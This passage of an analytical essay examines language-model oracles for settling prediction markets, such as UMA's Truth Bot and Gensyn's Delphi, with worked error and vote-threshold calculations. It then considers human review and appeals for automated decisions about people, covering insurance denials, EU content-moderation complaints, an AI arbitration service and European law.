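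The disputed questions may also have been easier than they sound. Nine in ten successful disputes in May 2025 were over answers that came too early, and the right answer to many of those questions would have been plain by the time a model answered them. Sports accounted for 31.5% of all disputed events, more than any other category. Wen and colleagues don't report how many of the 259 markets resolved "No", so it is unclear how much better the models did than a rule of always answering "No".

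Later web pages could have raised the scores further, since only an instruction in the prompt kept the models from using them. The newer models could also have read about older rulings during training, while GPT-4o came out before most of these disputes. The search version of GPT-4o had web access and still agreed with the rulings least, so copying them from the web can't have been easy. A test using only pages archived before each decision would show whether later pages raised the scores.

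Even without any leak, agreement with a contested decision is different from accuracy. DeepSeek differed from the official result on 27 markets. If those were yes-or-no questions with a true answer, one side was wrong each time, but the score doesn't show which. Both could also have been wrong on some of the other 232 markets, where they agreed.

Suppose the official result is right 95% of the time, the model is right 94% of the time, and their errors are independent. They will agree on 0.95 × 0.94 + 0.05 × 0.06 = 89.6% of questions, the same as DeepSeek's score. If the official results were always right, a model with that score would be right only 89.6% of the time.

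An independent expert could narrow this down by reviewing the 27 disagreements without knowing the source of each answer. At 13 minutes each, this would take about six hours. The expert would also need to check a sample of the agreements for shared errors, and to set aside questions like the suit, where it is only possible to measure whether similar cases get similar rulings.

### Should a model's answer be harder to overturn?

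Gensyn proposes to keep voting by token holders, but a model would give the first answer and voters could overturn it only with a large majority. The company argues that this would protect correct answers from large token holders who have bet on the other side.

Let *ε* be the chance that the model is wrong and *α* the share of votes needed to overturn its answer. Someone who wants a false result can get it in two ways. If the model is right, they have to overturn its answer, which takes a share *α* of the votes. If the model is wrong, they only have to stop other people from correcting it, which takes slightly more than 1 − *α*. Gensyn defines the system's vulnerability as the larger of

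(1 − *ε*)(1 − *α*) and *εα*.

Each expression multiplies the chance of a situation by a measure of how easy an attack would be in it. Raising the threshold *α* makes a correct answer safer but a wrong answer harder to fix. The two expressions are equal when *α* = 1 − *ε*, and the vulnerability is then *ε*(1 − *ε*). For a model that is wrong 5% of the time, the best threshold is a 95% majority, which gives a vulnerability of 4.75%, compared with 47.5% for a simple majority.

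The argument holds only if the first answer is neutral, meaning that nobody's bets can influence it. A human proposer can see the bets and submit a false answer on purpose, so *ε* could take any value. The best threshold is then a simple majority, which has a vulnerability of 50%. Gensyn models UMA's actual system this way, though UMA's documentation requires 65% of staked tokens to agree.

If the model is wrong and correcting it takes 95% of the votes, anyone with more than 5% can keep the false answer in place. The Journal found that ten wallets held more than half of the votes in most disputes, so the largest wallet in each of those disputes must have held more than 5%. UMA.rocks, with 8%, could block a correction alone.

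Gensyn's measure doesn't show this because it averages over how many votes an attacker might have. The table instead shows the percentage of questions on which an attacker with a given share of the votes could force a wrong answer or keep one in place. It assumes that the model is wrong 5% of the time and that everyone except the attacker votes honestly.

| Attacker's share of votes | Simple majority | Two-thirds majority | 95% majority |
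|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| 40% | 0% | 5% | 5% |
| 60% | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| 96% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A 95% threshold is far better than a simple majority if someone controls 60% of the votes, but worse if the largest holder has 8%. A two-thirds threshold protects in both cases, yet its vulnerability under Gensyn's formula is about 32%, nearly seven times that of the 95% threshold. An operator should check how many votes the largest holders and their likely allies have before choosing a threshold.

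Honest disagreement also matters, because Gensyn assumes that all the other voters know the truth and vote for it. In the market on Israel and Hezbollah, 87% agreed. That majority would have been too small to overturn the opposite answer if a model had given it first, even with nobody trying to manipulate the result. Gensyn recommends fixing ambiguous questions by wording them better, so its proposal offers no remedy for disputes like this one.

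Gensyn suggests basing the majority needed to overturn an answer on the model's confidence. If the model reported a 2% chance of being wrong, voters would need a 98% majority to overturn it. This requires well-calibrated confidence, and even then confident errors would be the hardest to correct. Kota's confident, unanimous answers were about 98% accurate, so slightly more than 2% of the votes would be enough to block the correction of any of the 12 errors among them.

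Fixing the model in advance also doesn't stop people from tampering with its evidence. Gensyn's definition lets the answer depend on the state of the world, which includes the reading on the Paris airport sensor. If someone heated that sensor to win a bet, a model that copied the reading would still count as neutral, and the high threshold would protect the manipulator. Gensyn acknowledges that tampering with sources needs separate treatment and leaves most of that work for later.

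Borrowing UMA's rollover rule could reduce the problem. If most voters rejected the model's answer but fell short of the threshold, the system could hold another vote or send the question to different arbitrators, instead of treating the model's answer as final. A holder with 8% of the votes could then delay a correction but could no longer force a payout based on the model's mistake.

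## What happens when the safeguards are combined?

UMA's Truth Bot, which recommends answers to Polymarket questions, is the best-documented attempt to build several safeguards into one oracle. It uses different sources for different kinds of question, compares its answers with market prices and can decline to answer, but people still submit the proposals that lead to payouts.

### How the Truth Bot works

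UMA first tried to automate the proposer's job around mid-2024. According to UMA's *AI Is Helping Us Find the Truth. Here’s How* (2025), an outside contributor built a program that ran on a local computer and scraped the web for evidence. The program was right about 60% of the time. Always answering "No" would have scored roughly the same on Kota's questions. UMA mainly blamed the scraping, which often failed to find current, verifiable information.

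The Truth Bot followed in March 2025. It began as a single request to the search service Perplexity, which sometimes made up answers and did badly on prices and scores. A three-layer version replaced it (UMA, 2025).

A router first sorts each question into prices, sports or general. Price and sports questions go to Code-Runner, which writes a short script to query the cryptocurrency exchange Binance or the sports service SportsData IO. General questions go to Perplexity, and the bot deletes any sentence in the reply that lacks a link to a source. If the classification is uncertain, the router sends the question to both.

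An overseer then checks the answer's format and dates and compares the answer with the price on Polymarket. If traders give the opposite answer a chance of 85% or more, the overseer rejects the bot's answer and sends the question back with a hint, for example that a citation is missing or a time zone is wrong. After four failed attempts, the bot replies "Too Early", waits five minutes and starts again.

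The price check could have stopped the Glen Powell error, but if every new search had also missed the announcement, the bot would have kept replying "Too Early". A live version would need a rule for passing such questions to a person.

### What the Truth Bot's record shows

Published figures for the bot's accuracy disagree, and Kota's thesis gives both 90% and 78%. Both figures come from UMA, whose June 2025 announcement gives "upwards of 90%" in its summary and about 78% in its results. The 78% covers all markets, while the often-quoted 95% excludes 50-50 and "Too Early" cases. On questions about how often someone would say a particular word, the bot was right only 72% of the time, even excluding "Too Early" cases, partly because it had to find a recording and count words in a poor transcript.

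It's unclear what explains the gap between 78% and 95%. UMA's announcement attributes it to the bot's caution, which suggests that the bot often replied "Too Early" when people already had an answer. If that explains the whole gap, the bot answered about 82% of markets (0.78 / 0.95) and got 95% of those right. But UMA's later post mentions premature proposals, and Allen and colleagues found that the bot sometimes answered before the deadline. Premature answers are worse than excessive caution because they can lose the bond or pay the wrong side, rather than just delay a payout.

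The bot also had more human help than these percentages show. It ran only after a person had proposed an answer, and UMA treated the proposal as a sign that the evidence probably existed. A proposal can also move the market price, so the overseer may have been checking the bot's answer partly against the proposer's. A bot that had to decide for itself when to answer might do worse.

There seems to be no record of the bot ever proposing with money at stake. UMA's posts from June and July 2025 all describe it as publishing recommendations alongside human proposers. UMA said the bot might later propose directly, but doesn't appear to have announced that it did. The trial therefore provides little evidence about manipulation, since nobody could profit from planting a false article for a bot whose answers moved no money.

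UMA says it wants a system in which "AI proposes and humans decide". On an optimistic oracle, however, people decide only if someone disputes the proposal. UMA lists as an open question how to reward people for challenging a model's mistakes.

### Comparing designs on 1,000 questions

Nobody seems to have tested a full combination of safeguards with money at stake, but Kota's results allow a rough comparison. Scaled to 1,000 questions, the three models' confidence-weighted vote makes 166 errors:

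| Group | Questions | Model errors |
|---|---|---|
| All agree, high confidence | 474 | 10 |
| All agree, lower confidence | 349 | 86 |
| Models split 2–1 | 177 | 70 |

Suppose that reviewers of escalated questions and arbitrators of disputes are each wrong 5% of the time, and that their mistakes are unrelated. Suppose also that outsiders notice half of all wrong answers during a dispute window and never dispute a correct one. The designs then compare as follows.

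| Design | Human decisions | Wrong final answers |
|---|---|---|
| Accept every model answer | 0 | 166 |
| Escalate split votes | 177 | 105 |
| Accept every model answer, with a dispute window | 83 | 87 |
| Escalate split votes, with a dispute window | 230 | 55 |
| People answer everything | 1,000 | 50 |
| Escalate all but unanimous, confident answers | 526 | 36 |
| The same, with a dispute window | 545 | 19 |

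Escalating everything except the unanimous, confident answers leaves 10 errors by the model and 26 by human reviewers. A dispute window that covered only the model's answers would remove about five of these errors. The last row assumes that outsiders can also dispute the reviewers' answers, which removes 17.

A dispute window alone would match the 36 errors only if outsiders caught about 82% of the model's mistakes. They would dispute 136 wrong answers and miss 30, and the arbitrators would get about seven of the disputes wrong. Deciding 136 disputes takes far fewer human decisions than 526 reviews, but someone still has to find the errors. At 13 minutes per question, the reviews would take 114 hours, while one person checking all 1,000 answers would need 217 hours. The operator doesn't pay for the outsiders' time, so its own costs understate the full cost of a dispute window.

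The comparison depends heavily on how reliable people are. The next table varies their error rate, both as reviewers and as arbitrators.

| Human error rate | Wrong answers with escalation | Share of errors a window alone must catch to match |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15 | 92% |
| 5% | 36 | 82% |
| 10% | 63 | 69% |
| 20% | 115 | 38% |

Escalation stops helping when people are wrong on about 30% of the escalated questions, because that is the models' own error rate on them.

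A better model would lower that limit. Suppose a newer one makes 50 errors in 1,000 questions, and its confidence separates good answers from bad ones as well as in Kota's test. About 47 of the errors would be among the 526 escalated questions, an error rate of 9%. Reviewers who were wrong 5% of the time would reduce the total from 50 errors to 29, or one fewer error per 25 reviews. Reviewers who were wrong 10% of the time would raise it to 56. An operator who upgraded the model but kept the old escalation rule could therefore pay for hundreds of reviews that made the results worse.

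### Reviewers get the hardest questions

A reviewer's average error rate is a poor guide to their accuracy on escalated questions, because escalation removes the easy ones. Suppose a reviewer is wrong on 2% of the questions that the models find easy and 8% of the rest. Their average error rate across all 1,000 questions is about 5%, but they would make 42 mistakes on the escalated questions instead of the 26 expected at that rate. With the models' 10 errors, the total would be 52, the same as if the reviewer had answered everything, so escalation would still save 474 reviews but would no longer improve accuracy.

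Showing reviewers the model's reasoning could make this worse. Kota cites an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. The models were wrong on 156 of the 526 escalated questions. If reviewers accepted a quarter of those wrong answers, they would make 39 mistakes, in addition to any they made independently. An operator could reduce the risk by having reviewers record an answer before they see the model's.

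If more questions are escalated than reviewers can handle, the operator can shorten the queue by letting the model answer when it is less confident. By Kota's figures, raising coverage from 50% to 75% would halve the queue from 500 questions to 250, but model errors would rise from 13 to 74, and total errors, including reviewers' mistakes, from 38 to 87. The operator would see the shorter queue immediately but might not learn of the extra errors unless someone disputed or audited the answers.

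It is reasonable to loosen the escalation threshold somewhat when the queue is long, because the threshold takes into account the harm from waiting, which grows with the queue. But the operator should release the smallest contracts first. A few large contracts attract most of the trading, so this could clear much of the queue while putting little money at risk.

### Challengers can repeat the oracle's mistakes

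A dispute window adds less protection if the challengers consult the same models as the oracle. In Kota's data, DeepSeek was wrong on 209 of the 1,189 questions, and Llama gave the same wrong answer on 161 of them. If an oracle used DeepSeek's answers and a simple program disputed every answer on which Llama disagreed, the program would catch only 48 of those 209 errors, or 23%.

The challenger would also dispute 62 correct answers, because Llama was wrong on some questions that DeepSeek got right. It would win only 44% of its disputes, but it needs to win 75% to break even on Polymarket's terms. Even if the arbitrators were always right, it would lose an average of about $314 per dispute. Its owner would soon stop running it or limit it to cases with stronger evidence. If the oracle had already escalated every answer on which the models disagreed, this challenger would catch no errors among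 the remaining answers.

Both models in this example read the same sources, so an operator who wants useful challenges might pay for new evidence, such as a document the oracle hadn't seen, rather than a second model's opinion.

Value limits can also weaken the dispute window, because they leave the model with contracts too small to justify a $750 bond. Gensyn suggests that obscure markets with hard questions carry less risk of manipulation because they attract less trading. Even if that is true, people are also less likely to challenge honest mistakes in those markets. A designer who gives the model only small contracts should lower the bond for them or pay people to check a sample.

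### When the price check fails

The Truth Bot's price check can fail when traders expect the oracle to make a mistake. Suppose they know an event happened but think there is a 30% chance the oracle will wrongly settle on "No". A "Yes" share is then worth about 70 cents. The overseer rejects a "No" only if the price of "Yes" is at least 85 cents, so it would accept the wrong answer.

Traders' doubts about the oracle can therefore be self-fulfilling. In the Strategy market, traders had priced in a "No" ruling before voting ended, so that answer would have passed a price check.

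Someone could also use the check to block a correct answer by pushing the price of the wrong one above 85 cents. This would be expensive in a busy market but could be cheap in one with few traders. An operator could make last-minute manipulation harder by comparing the answer with an average price from before anyone proposed it. But if the evidence appeared only recently, the older price would be out of date.

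### What Polymarket and UMA changed in 2026

Some of these problems call for different settings on different questions. UMA's managed oracle, introduced in August 2025, already allowed this. Its governance proposal, *UMIP-189*, gives the platform using the oracle control over the bond, the dispute window and who may propose.

In July 2026, OpenZeppelin (2026) audited a new contract that connects this oracle to version 2 of Polymarket's markets. Polymarket registers each question with its rules and a range for how long the dispute window can be. UMA's software then opens the request for an answer and chooses the bond, the reward and the window. Separating the two steps lets UMA reject a badly formed question before committing any money to it.

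The 2026 changes also let an operator pause and unpause a request, but only until someone proposes an answer. This could prevent premature proposals, the main cause of successful disputes. Before a proposal, UMA can also raise or lower the reward, for example to attract a proposer to a difficult question.

Adjustable windows would let UMA allow two hours for disputes over a football score and two days for a question about a treaty. But OpenZeppelin found that if UMA raises the minimum window for all questions, any shorter window it had already set for a particular question stays in force. UMA decided not to change the code and said it would review such settings by hand. If it lengthened the windows after an attack but missed some, those questions would still have the shorter windows and less protection.

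Once the window closes, the managed oracle also requires an authorised account, called the resolver, to settle an undisputed answer before it becomes final. Whoever controls that account can hold back an obviously wrong answer that nobody disputed in time. Polymarket's administrator or arbitrator can also settle a market directly if the oracle gets stuck.

These powers could stop some errors that the other safeguards miss, but they depend on a few people acting honestly and promptly, as OpenZeppelin's audit assumes they will. If a new request replaces a dispute, a successful challenger can't recover the bond from that dispute until the resolver acts. The challenger may have to wait for their money, which makes disputing less attractive.

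The audit covers what the code allows but not how UMA and Polymarket will use it. Polymarket plans to move new markets to version 2 in November 2026, so there are no figures yet on whether the changes reduce errors or delays. Neither company seems to have tried linking the settings to a model's confidence, for example by lengthening the window when several models disagree on a question.

### A live platform where models settle every market

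Gensyn's Delphi already uses models to settle real markets. The Block reported its launch in April 2026, when only invited users could create markets. Gensyn's *Building Delphi* describes it as live on the company's main network, with trading open to all.

The creator of each market chooses the model that will settle it and writes the prompt. Gensyn's *How AI Settlement Works*, written for Delphi's test version, describes two options. A commercial model such as GPT-5.3 or Claude 4.6 can search the web itself, but nobody can repeat its run exactly. The other option is an open model that runs in Gensyn's reproducible software, but the creator has to look up the evidence and paste it into the prompt.

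Gensyn gives the example of a market on whether oil will exceed $120. The creator finds and enters a price of $107, and the model answers "No". If the creator had entered $127 by mistake, the model would presumably have answered "Yes", and a rerun would have confirmed that answer.

The creator may also have an interest in the result, since creators keep a position in their own markets and earn 1.5% of the trading volume once the market settles. Traders can inspect the data the creator entered and may spot a false figure, but Gensyn's account of settlement includes no dispute window or human review to correct it.

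Delphi's deadline also discourages waiting. According to Gensyn's *Settling a Market*, the creator has 24 hours after the market closes to settle it. If the creator misses the deadline, the market settles automatically and the creator loses the money they put in at the start. A creator waiting for a late official figure therefore has a strong reason to settle the market using whatever information is available, whereas the Truth Bot can keep replying "Too Early" until a result appears.

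Gensyn advises traders to look for creators with a high settlement rate. That rate is the share of a creator's markets that the creator has settled, so a creator who settled every market wrongly could still score 100%.

There seems to be no published record of Delphi's accuracy. Gensyn told The Block that the test version had recorded "millions" in trading volume, which shows interest but not reliability. Gensyn says testing showed that vague prompts were the easiest way to get a wrong settlement, and it now offers creators templates for different subjects. It doesn't say how many markets settled wrongly before or after that change.

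Gensyn also promotes Delphi as a "closed loop" in which AI judges settle markets that AI traders have priced. Such a loop could make a price check nearly useless. If the trading programs and the judge use similar models and read the same articles, the price will tend to match the judge's ruling even when both are wrong.

In its research on oracle design, Gensyn suggests a "dispute ladder" that would restore some of the missing safeguards. A cheap model would answer first, anyone could pay to have a more expensive model reconsider, and token holders would vote only as a last resort. This could avoid many votes if the second model were much better than the first. But if the second model's errors overlapped with the first's as much as Llama's did with DeepSeek's, it would correct fewer than a quarter of the mistakes that reached it, and traders would have to pay again for a vote on the rest.

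## Do the same safeguards work when the decision is about a person?

A trader in a prediction market chooses to bet, can read the rules first, and has an opponent who loses money if a wrong answer stands. Someone whose insurance claim, benefit or social media account depends on an automated decision usually did not choose the system and may not know that a model was involved. If the system wrongly turns them down, nobody else loses money, so others have little reason to check the decision.

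The organisation that runs the system does have a reason to look for mistakes in the person's favour. Suppose an insurer's model wrongly approves 50 claims and wrongly rejects another 50. If auditors find 40 of the wrong approvals and only five of the wrongly rejected claimants appeal, the insurer's records will show eight times as many wrong approvals as wrong rejections. Adjusting the model to fit those records would make it reject more claims, even though both mistakes were equally common.

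### When a small sum is a large loss

Under a value limit, every $400 decision counts as equally minor, but the harm depends on who loses the money. Economists often assume that a loss hurts in proportion to the share of a person's wealth it takes. On that assumption, losing $400 is as bad for someone with $500 in savings as losing $40,000 is for someone with $50,000.

A missed payment can also cause other losses, such as late fees or an eviction. Counting these losses lowers the threshold for review in the earlier escalation formula. If a review costs $100 and the reviewer is wrong 3% of the time, a $400 payment justifies a review only when the model has more than a 28% chance of being wrong. If the designer counts the harm as $4,000 because the claimant would fall behind on rent, the threshold drops to 5.5%.

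Some decisions involve no payment, so a cap set in money would class them as trivial. Appeals Centre Europe reviews social media decisions, and its *Transparency Report* (2026) points out that people whose accounts are suspended can lose their friends, their memories or a crucial source of income. A medical scan may cost a few hundred dollars, but the delay caused by refusing it could let a disease progress.

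Money is a better measure of the harm from a wrong approval than from a wrong rejection, because the insurer bears the cost and can absorb many small losses. A designer could therefore let the model approve claims below a cap but send every rejection to a person. Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the US public health insurance for older and disabled people, gives an idea of the workload. Its insurers often require prior authorisation, which means a doctor must get the insurer's agreement before treatment. KFF, a US health-policy research organisation, reports in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) that insurers approved 92% of requests in full and refused the other 4.1 million at least in part. Checking those refusals at 13 minutes each would occupy about 440 full-time reviewers, and medical cases probably take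 longer than market questions.

### How many people appeal?

For most decisions about people, the equivalent of a dispute window is a right to appeal. The person usually doesn't have to post a bond, but must understand the decision, learn that an appeal is possible and gather the evidence. The table combines KFF's Medicare figures with those in KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), which covers private plans sold through the government website HealthCare.gov.

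| Type of decision | Denials | Share appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, prior authorisation, 2024 | 4.1 million | 11.5% | 81% |
| Traditional Medicare, prior authorisation, 2022 | 72,000 | 6.4% | 29% |
| HealthCare.gov plans, in-network claims, 2024 | 85 million | 0.3% | 34% |

These figures combine decisions made by people and by software, and they don't show whether a language model was involved in any of them. They are evidence about whether people use appeals, not about how accurate models are.

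Many insured adults don't know their appeal rights. In KFF's 2023 survey, 40% believed they could appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert, 51% were unsure and 9% thought they couldn't. In 2024, HealthCare.gov customers who lost an appeal to their insurer took at least 5,881 cases to an outside reviewer, about 4% of the denials that insurers had upheld.

### Why successful appeals don't reveal the error rate

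Nobody reviewed the 88.5% of Medicare Advantage denials that people didn't appeal, and those could be much better or much worse. So the 81% doesn't show that most denials are wrong.

Suppose people appeal a share *a* of denials and win a share *o* of those appeals. If every appeal reaches the right answer, the share of all denials that are wrong must lie between

*ao* and *ao* + (1 − *a*).

The share of denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 9% to 98% for Medicare Advantage, and from 0.1% to 99.8% for HealthCare.gov plans. The lower figure in each range assumes that every denial without an appeal was correct, and the upper figure assumes that they were all wrong. For HealthCare.gov plans, appeals are therefore almost no help in estimating the overall error rate.

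To narrow the range, we would need to know who appeals. If people are equally likely to appeal right and wrong denials, 81% of Medicare Advantage denials are wrong. If they are ten times as likely to appeal a wrong one, the figure is 29%. It could also be higher than 81% if the people with the strongest cases are too ill to appeal.

Ranking services by how often appeals succeed can be misleading. In traditional Medicare in 2022, people appealed 1.5% of denials for certain medical equipment and supplies and won 64% of those appeals. They appealed 20% of denials for non-emergency ambulance transport and won 26% of those appeals. Equipment looks worse by success rate, but appeals reversed about 5% of all the ambulance denials and only 1% of the equipment denials. Neither comparison shows which service had more mistaken denials.

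A successful appeal doesn't always mean the original decision-maker reasoned badly, either. KFF notes that some requests may have lacked a required document, which the doctor then supplied on appeal. A model would face the same problem Kota's models had with Glen Powell, where missing evidence looked like a reason to answer "No". An oracle that could abstain and ask for the document would spare the patient the denial and the appeal. This might help often. Of the denial reasons that HealthCare.gov insurers reported, 25% were administrative, a category that includes missing information, and only 5% were about medical necessity.

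An operator could measure the error rate by having people review a random sample of denials, including those nobody appealed. A sample of 1,000 would give the rate to within about three percentage points. Even millions of appeals couldn't do this, because people choose whether to appeal.

### Complaints about social media posts

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives users the right to complain to a platform that removes their post or suspends their account. Complaining takes little effort. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users challenged 165 million decisions and platforms reversed 30% of them.

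The next table uses figures from Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati's *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed?* (2026), a Danish government study of what platforms reported for the second half of 2025. It counts both full and partial reversals.

| Platform | Complaints per month in the EU | Share reversed | Median time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 2.5 million | 46% | 1.9 hours |
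| Instagram | 1.4 million | 40% | 12 minutes |
| Facebook | 1.1 million | 30% | 1.1 hours |
| X | 105,000 | 6% | 104 hours |
| LinkedIn | 25,000 | 69% | 7 hours |

Three quarters of the complaints to X never reached a decision. Among those that did, the share reversed was about 24%, so X's 6% doesn't mean that its moderation is unusually accurate.

The platforms describe their systems as automated tools, a term that covers much more than language models. These tools have to handle images and video as well as text. TikTok's moderation is among the most automated. According to Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, software alone processed 91% of the decisions that TikTok filed in the EU's public database.

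TikTok also reports that its automated moderation has a precision of 97.6%, meaning that 97.6% of the items it acts on break the rules. At that rate, about 6.2 million of the 259 million actions that TikTok took on its own initiative in those six months would have been mistakes. But TikTok received about 15 million complaints in the same period and reversed 46% of them, or about 6.9 million. That is more than the total number of mistakes implied by its precision, even if every wrongly moderated user had complained.

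The two figures don't cover exactly the same decisions. Some complaints concern actions that followed a user's report, and TikTok may have softened some penalties that were partly justified. Still, the comparison suggests that the published precision is too high or measures something other than what users would call a mistake. The size of the gap is also uncertain because Trujillo and colleagues found only 169 million of these TikTok actions in the public database, which would imply 4.1 million mistakes at the published precision.

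### When a successful appeal changes nothing

Users can also take disputes to independent bodies, most of which are free to use. Appeals Centre Europe made more than 10,200 decisions in the year to March 2026, taking 65 days on average. It disagreed with the platform in 59% of the 2,907 cases where it could see the content.

In another 7,378 cases, the platform didn't supply the content, and the centre ruled for the user by default. Counting these would raise the share of decisions against platforms to 88%, but a default ruling doesn't show whether the post broke the rules. The problem is worst for suspended accounts, where the harm can be greatest. Of more than 5,000 eligible disputes over suspensions, the centre received enough content to review fewer than 150.

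On Polymarket, both sides can look up the evidence, and the contract pays out according to the final ruling. In a dispute under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), the platform that made the decision holds the evidence and may ignore the dispute body's recommendation, which isn't binding. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, gives figures from User Rights, a German dispute body that employs two of the paper's authors. TikTok's final treatment of the content matched the recommendation in nearly 90% of cases, compared with about 13% for Meta's platforms.

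### A model that drafts arbitration awards

Instead of waiting for an appeal, a person can approve every decision before it takes effect. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), which administers private dispute resolution, has built an "AI arbitrator" on this principle. *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025) announced the launch on 3 November 2025. The service handles two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator can decide from documents, without a hearing. Sinnott, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, adds that both parties must opt in and that the case must have begun after the launch date.

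Gorer (2026) explains in *AI Arbitration* that the software reviews the parties' submissions, identifies the issues, summarises the case and drafts an award. A trained human arbitrator then reviews the draft. The AAA also describes the parties as the first level of human oversight.

In an October 2025 information sheet, the American Arbitration Association (2025) advertises cost savings of at least 35% and time savings of 20% to 25%. The service had not yet opened, so these can't be results from live use. *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), an article by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, reports that the system had still not issued its first award by March 2026. There was therefore no record of how often arbitrators change the drafts, which would be more useful than the savings figures for judging whether the human review works.

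The AAA also chose cases that resemble a prediction market more than a benefit claim. Each party knows and has agreed that a model will write the draft, and each stands to lose money if the other side wins by mistake. A good record in these disputes would be weak evidence of how well the same design would work for a claimant who has no lawyer and didn't know about the model.

### Do reviewers correct the model or just approve it?

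Requiring a person to sign every decision helps only if that person would notice a bad draft. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation without checking it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 1999 study by Skitka and colleagues, in which university students doing a simulated flight task followed automated recommendations that they wouldn't have made themselves. They also cross-checked their instruments less when the automation was present.

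*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises later reviews covering aviation, medicine and the military, in which people were especially likely to skip their own checks when they had a lot to attend to. These studies looked at older kinds of automation, and language models' fluent explanations may make the problem worse.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) tested people who judged questions with help from an AI system they knew was usually, but not always, right. In one of its two studies, people could question the system freely, in some cases after an intervention meant to improve their judgement. The paper concludes that it is hard to give such judges meaningful help. An insurance reviewer is in a similar position because most drafts from a good model will be correct, and checking them will usually seem a waste of time.

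A reviewer's approval rate is weak evidence of whether they are checking the drafts. If a model is right 95% of the time, a perfect reviewer approves 950 drafts in 1,000, and a reviewer who never reads them approves all 1,000. Someone who rejects 50 at random has the same approval rate as the perfect reviewer but catches only two or three of the 50 errors.

An operator could learn more about how often a reviewer catches errors by occasionally inserting drafts it knows are wrong, and withdrawing them before they affect anyone. If a reviewer caught 30 out of 50, their true detection rate would probably be between 46% and 74%. If the model was wrong 5% of the time, a 60% detection rate would leave 2% of final decisions wrong, assuming the reviewer didn't change any correct decisions to wrong ones.

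*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists several ways to discourage automatic approval. Besides having reviewers record their own judgement first, the operator can require a written reason for agreeing as well as for disagreeing. If only disagreement requires a reason, approving the draft becomes the quickest way to finish. The operator can also audit a sample of approvals and limit each reviewer's workload. A reviewer who needs 13 minutes per case can decide about 37 in an eight-hour day. With a target of 200, they have less than two and a half minutes per case and will have to trust the model on most of them.

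These measures use up some of the time the model was supposed to save. If human review suddenly becomes much cheaper after a model starts writing the drafts, the reviewers may be working more efficiently or they may have stopped checking, and it is impossible to tell which from the cost figures alone.

### What European law requires

Since May 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest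 the decision.

Having a person sign off on a decision as a formality isn't enough to avoid Article 22. European data protection authorities say the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an automatically calculated credit score can itself count as the decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, a model's draft could count as the decision if reviewers nearly always follow it.

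But where an exception applies, the human review may happen only if someone asks for it. The US appeal figures suggest that people might rarely ask, although Europeans may behave differently.

The DSA separately requires social media platforms to decide complaints under the supervision of suitably qualified staff, and not solely by automated means. Instagram decides half of its complaints within 12 minutes, so it is unclear how much supervision each one gets. The Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati notes that readers can't tell from the platforms' reports whether people or algorithms review the complaints.

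The EU's AI Act goes further for uses it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop them. Organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. Unlike the GDPR's right to human intervention, these duties apply even if the affected person doesn't complain.

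The EU has postponed these rules until 2 December 2027 for uses on the Act's own high-risk list, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. The list includes deciding who is eligible for public benefits, as well as some uses by courts and in alternative dispute resolution. For insurance, it includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health cover, but not settling claims. It doesn't include ordinary content moderation. So a driver whose own insurer uses a model to reject a claim would probably have to rely on the GDPR even after 2027.
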